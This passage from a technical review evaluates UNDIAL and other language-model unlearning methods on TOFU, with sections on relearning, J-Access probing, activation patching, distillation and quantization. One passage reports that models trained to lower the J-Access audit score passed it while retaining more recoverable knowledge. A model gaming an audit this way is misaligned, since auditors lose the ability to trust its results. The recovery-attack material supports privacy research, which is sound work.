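| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
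| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on text it should forget, AltPO trains it to give made-up alternative answers, and the two "Idk" methods train it to say "I don't know".

UNDIAL came third, well ahead of NPO. The retain-only model scores only 0.31 on memorization because it can guess some words of answers it never saw, so more forgetting isn't always better. UNDIAL's 0.27 is the second closest to that score, after SimNPO's. NPO's 0.52 means that it made the true answers less likely than a model that had never seen them would, which membership inference attacks can detect.

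UNDIAL did less well on utility, keeping 0.78 of the model's utility, about the same as gradient difference, while NPO kept 0.99. So NPO doesn't have to collapse if it has retain data, a small forget set and well-chosen settings. UNDIAL's stability is therefore an advantage mainly when retain data is missing, tuning is difficult or training might run too long. Dorna and colleagues didn't test those conditions, so their results don't contradict the curves from MUSE-News.

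The tuning procedure also affected the ranking. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility. They left out privacy because measuring it requires a retain-only model, which nobody has in practice. This favors forgetting past the retain-only level, so milder settings might have given NPO a better privacy score. For UNDIAL, the chosen setting had a harmonic mean of only 0.40. If one of the other 26 settings had forgotten much more with a modest loss of utility, the procedure would have picked it.

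Dorna and colleagues also rank the methods by memorization and utility alone. Gradient difference rises from last place to first with a score of 0.87, NPO scores 0.69, and UNDIAL drops to seventh with 0.40. But the retain-only model would score 0.47 by this formula, lower than six of the eight methods, so this ranking is a poor measure of successful unlearning and less informative than the one that includes privacy.

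### UNDIAL as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still use UNDIAL as a baseline, and its results vary a lot with the model and settings. In *Less is More*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the same share of TOFU from two models. On the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, UNDIAL's score for general ability fell from 0.598 to 0.560, the smallest drop among the six older methods they tested. NPO's score fell to 0.418 and GA's to zero. On Llama-2-7B, UNDIAL's score fell from 0.623 to 0.518, and NPO, SimNPO and gradient difference all scored higher. *EvoMU* (2026) also lists UNDIAL among the methods that forget too much and lose a lot of utility when removing 10% of TOFU.

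NPO thus kept almost all of its utility in one test and lost 30% of it in another, on the same benchmark with a model of the same size. UNDIAL's two results on that model are easier to reconcile, because Dorna and colleagues include fluency in their utility score and Tan and colleagues report it separately. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the fluency of UNDIAL's answers about forgotten authors fell from 0.855 to 0.592, lower than for any other method except GA. Combining that drop with the small loss of general ability gives about 0.80, close to Dorna and colleagues' 0.78. UNDIAL's low utility in Dorna and colleagues' test may therefore come mostly from clumsy answers about the forgotten authors, which would be a milder fault than losing knowledge of everything else. However, the settings of the two runs may differ.

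Tan and colleagues also tried unlearning without the original data, using synthetic prompts about the people to be forgotten. UNDIAL then forgot very little. Its answers still had a 0.818 overlap with the true ones, compared with 0.295 when it trained on the real forget set. This would be expected from a method that lowers the logits of tokens in the text it is given. Most of the other older methods also forgot little, and GA forgot more only by ruining the model.

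The privacy results are more consistent. In Tan and colleagues' main test, UNDIAL had the worst leakage score of all the methods, −96 on the smaller model and −95 on the larger one, although it had made the answers very hard to extract. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) includes UNDIAL among eleven baselines and tests statistically whether each unlearned model can be told apart from the retain-only model on TOFU's forget set. For UNDIAL, the average base-10 logarithm of the p-value was −12.4, where 0 would mean no detectable difference. That comparison used OpenUnlearning's default settings, with a learning rate of 0.00001, the lowest of the three that Dorna and colleagues tried for UNDIAL. Better settings probably reduce the leakage, since their tuned version reached a privacy score of 0.48, up from 0.10 before unlearning, but that is still far below the retain-only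 model's 1.00.

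## Whether the unlearned data can be recovered

A model that no longer writes "Oslo" after "Anna Berg lives in" may still represent the fact internally, and a little further training may bring the answer back. Output tests cover only what the model writes, so researchers also read its intermediate computations, or transplant them into another model, to check whether it still represents the fact. They test whether the answer returns by changing the weights slightly, through brief training or rounding, and testing the outputs again.

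Dong and colleagues tested only the model's outputs. They report no relearning or quantization tests, although their introduction cites extraction attacks as a reason for unlearning. They object to methods that train an auxiliary model to memorize the sensitive text, because anyone who obtained that model would have the data. UNDIAL's teacher has also memorized the text. Its owner can delete the teacher after training, but this helps only if the student no longer contains the data.

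### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train the unlearned model on forgotten material and measure how fast the knowledge returns. They need a control because any model can learn a sentence it is shown. They can give the same training to a model trained only on the retained data, or they can train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. If training on facts about one invented author brings back facts about another, the model must already have contained them.

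Yin and colleagues used twenty examples to bring back much of the rest of the forget set. Among experiments that include UNDIAL, theirs gives the most direct evidence on whether unlearned data can be recovered.

OpenUnlearning offers relearning, quantization and probing of internal states as stress tests. Dorna and colleagues used relearning to check how reliable the usual measures of forgetting are. They trained unlearned models and a retain-only model, which had not been trained on the forget set before, on that set. They then measured the rise in ROUGE, the overlap between a model's answers and the true ones, and divided the retain-only model's rise by each unlearned model's, capping the ratio at 1. The average ratio was 0.48, so the unlearned models typically gained about twice as much as the retain-only model. This average covers a pool of models and isn't specific to UNDIAL.

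### J-Access

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit that reports UNDIAL separately. It covers 398 unlearned models that OpenUnlearning released, all trained to forget 10% of TOFU. Its score, J-Access, measures how often a forgotten author's name is still available inside a model that doesn't output it.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a vector called a hidden state to the next. The simplest way to read a hidden state is to multiply it by the model's output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This can fail after unlearning, because training may have changed how the middle layers encode a fact without removing it. Song and colleagues therefore use a Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of average derivatives to approximate the effect of the remaining layers. The usual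 output step then ranks all tokens in the vocabulary.

They asked each model questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the answer, and kept only those where the model didn't produce the name. A name counted as accessible if any piece of it ranked among the top ten tokens at any of the layers and positions they inspected. If A is the share of these questions with an accessible name, the score is

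J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_retain-only) / (A_original − A_retain-only).

A score of 0 means the name is no more accessible than in the retain-only model, and 1 means it is as accessible as before unlearning. If names were accessible for 60% of the questions in the original model, 20% in the retain-only model and 55% in the unlearned one, the score would be (55 − 20)/(60 − 20), or about 0.88.

That happens to be the median for UNDIAL.

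| Method | Models above the retain-only level | Significantly above it | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| RMU | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| AltPO | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| IdkDPO | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| All | 85% | 73% | 0.69 |

The typical UNDIAL model moved only about an eighth of the way to the retain-only model. Only IdkNLL, which just trains the model to say "I don't know", did worse.

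The pool includes models trained with weak settings, so the median is a poor measure of UNDIAL at its best. For example, the OpenUnlearning trials included γ = 3, which barely lowers the targets for firmly memorized tokens, so a model trained toward those targets should remain internally similar to the original. But weak settings don't easily explain why every UNDIAL model was above the retain-only level, including those trained with stronger settings. Facts learned in ordinary pretraining may also behave differently from TOFU's invented ones.

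Song and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts recovery. They selected models across a range of methods and levels of forgetting, retrained them on questions about some of the forgotten authors, and tested them on questions about others. Models with higher J-Access took fewer training steps to bring the average probability of the held-out answers back to half its original level (rank correlation −0.70).

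J-Access was less strongly correlated with the number of facts revived. Song and colleagues counted a fact as revived if the overlap between the model's answer and the true answer rose from below half of the original model's score to at least half. After they subtracted the retain-only model's revival rate under the same training, the correlation with J-Access was 0.35. It was 0.45 when they compared only models made with the same method, and it was positive within all eight methods. UNDIAL models with higher J-Access therefore also tended to revive more facts, but Song and colleagues don't give a revival rate for UNDIAL alone.

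Among models that passed a standard test of forgetting, the correlation was only 0.18. These are the models someone would consider releasing, so J-Access is least informative where people would most want to use it. It also couldn't predict which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, the version of the score fixed in advance ranked them correctly 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. A low score therefore doesn't show that a particular fact, such as Anna Berg's address, is gone. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval pathway that many facts share, and that retraining on a few facts reopens it for the others.

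A low J-Access score can also be misleading. When Song and colleagues trained models to lower it directly, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that revived rose from 28% to 39%. The models had become better at passing the audit without losing the knowledge. NPO's median score of 0.00 therefore counts in its favor but doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased.

### Activation patching

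UNDIAL does much better on a different internal test, from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026). The test runs the original model on a question and its true answer, but at one layer it replaces the hidden states that predict the answer with those of the unlearned model. The original model's remaining layers then finish the computation. If the original model can still predict the answer, the unlearned model's states must carry the information.

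For each layer, the Unlearning Depth Score divides the drop in log-probability caused by transplanting the unlearned model's states into the original model by the drop caused by transplanting the retain-only model's states. Suppose the original model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.3 with the unlearned model's states and to 0.1 with the retain-only model's. The natural logarithm drops by 1.1 and 2.2 respectively, so this layer scores 0.5. The final score averages these ratios over the layers, giving more weight to layers where the retain-only states cause a larger drop. A score of 1 means the knowledge is erased to the retain-only level and 0 means it is intact, the reverse of J-Access.

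The measure gave sensible results on models whose training data was known. A model trained on half of the forget set scored 0.496. Across 30 models trained on the forgotten facts and 30 not trained on them, the score ranked a random pair, one from each group, correctly 97% of the time. A cutoff of 0.77 separated the two groups best.

UNDIAL scored 0.871, the highest of eight methods, while NPO scored 0.619. Taken alone, UNDIAL's score suggests that it removed most of the knowledge from inside the model.

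The depth score comes from one of 18 UNDIAL models, chosen for its balance of forgetting, privacy and utility, whereas J-Access covers the whole released pool. Song and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between the two scores, so a typical UNDIAL model with a J-Access of 0.88 probably has a much lower depth score than this one. The tests also have different targets, which are the author's name in the main version of J-Access and the specific answer, such as a birthplace or book title, in the depth score.

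The depth score also can't distinguish erasure from excessive suppression, because Lee, Kim and Jo count any ratio above 1 as 1. All their UNDIAL models used γ = 10, which would put the target for "Oslo" far below the retain-only model's 0.1. Hidden states that suppress an answer this strongly would get the full score even if they still encoded which answer to suppress. The same UNDIAL model scored only 0.091 on resistance to membership inference, where 1 would match the retain-only model. So its outputs still differed greatly from those of a model that had never seen the data, though the score doesn't show in which direction.

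Still, a high depth score seems to indicate some resistance to relearning. Song and colleagues found that retraining revived only 2.5% and 0% of facts in versions of gradient difference and RMU with depth scores of 0.97 and 0.99, compared with 80% and 70% in versions that scored 0.34 and 0.17. Fine-tuning can therefore produce models that resist at least this relearning test. A strongly tuned UNDIAL model might also resist it, but neither paper reports retraining results for its UNDIAL models.

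### Matching outputs and erasing knowledge

There is also a more general reason to doubt that UNDIAL erases data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning with a perfect target. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and another, the retain-only model, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the retain-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They did the same with arithmetic, where the knowledge to forget was multiplication and division.

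For comparison, they trained a second student from random weights to match the same predictions. They then retrained all the models on the forgotten material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and counting the fastest recovery. The student that started from the original weights relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the retain-only model, while the one that started from random weights relearned at about the same speed as the retain-only model.

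Both students learned from the same teacher and gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The original weights still contained something useful for Korean, even though it no longer showed in the model's outputs.

UNDIAL also starts from the original weights and trains only on outputs, but its target is weaker because it comes from the model that memorized the data and covers only the forget text. If matching a real retain-only model on all the data doesn't erase the knowledge, there is little reason to expect that matching this rougher target on part of the data will. UNDIAL's stability is a drawback here, because once the outputs match the target, the loss no longer pushes the weights to change, even if they still encode the knowledge.

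This is an argument by analogy, because the experiment used models with 100 million and 300 million parameters and removed whole skills. A few facts about one person may leave fainter traces than a language that made up half of the training data, but the J-Access results and Yin and colleagues' relearning test suggest that facts can also survive unlearning.

### Distilling into a noised copy

The random student points to a remedy, which is to unlearn first and then train a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs. The fresh model picks up what its teacher expresses and has no old weights in which other knowledge could survive. But this costs about as much as training from scratch, so Lee, Foote and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the damaged copy by training it to match the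 undamaged one. The starting weights for the repair are

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to replace. A larger α makes relearning slower but the repair longer.

At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining takes. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO still requires far more computation than UNDIAL, which only fine-tunes on the forget set.

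UNDO did less well at removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. It slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average, and the overall trade-off was no better than that of other methods. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute this to too little repair. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's original training data, and when they added more noise, the model didn't regain its abilities. In the small models, repair at α = 0.6 had taken roughly 20% to 35% of the pretraining data.

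They also used UNDIAL as a baseline in the language and arithmetic tests, after trying twelve learning rates for it. UNDO balanced retained ability and resistance to relearning better than UNDIAL at every attack strength. They plot these results but give no separate numbers for UNDIAL.

UNDIAL could presumably serve as the unlearning step in UNDO, but this combination wasn't tested. The distilled copy learns from the unlearned model's outputs, so it would also learn any memorized text that those outputs still reveal. In the arithmetic test, the model unlearned with RMU kept 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten operations, compared with 1.3% for a method that trains toward uniform predictions. RMU also damaged the retained operations more, and the copy distilled from its model was less resistant to relearning. An UNDIAL model that still ranks more than three quarters of the memorized tokens first,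 as the larger GPT-Neo models did, would pass much of the text on to its copy.

### Quantization

Companies often round a model's weights to save memory, which can accidentally undo unlearning. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its block. Suppose the nearest available values are 0.30 and 0.40, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both round to 0.30, so the change disappears. This is especially likely when unlearning uses a low learning rate to protect the rest of the model.

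Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models unlearned with some protection for general ability retained an average of 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. They tested variants of gradient ascent and NPO, but not UNDIAL.

Later tests on TOFU found a milder effect. Dorna and colleagues measured how much ROUGE rose after four-bit rounding and reported an average score of 0.93, where 1 means no rise. Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the test in 2026 with a pool of 150 models, 18 of them made with UNDIAL. They also counted falls in ROUGE, since rounding can damage a model's writing and make it look more forgetful than it is. ROUGE scored 0.934 and the share of answer tokens ranked first scored 0.984, where 1 means no change. They included only models that had kept at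 least 80% of their utility and counted as unlearned on the measure being tested, and they don't report results separately for each method.

Whether rounding the weights would undo UNDIAL's unlearning probably depends on the learning rate. Runs at 0.0001 or 0.0003 should move the weights farther than runs at 0.00001, and larger changes are more likely to survive rounding.
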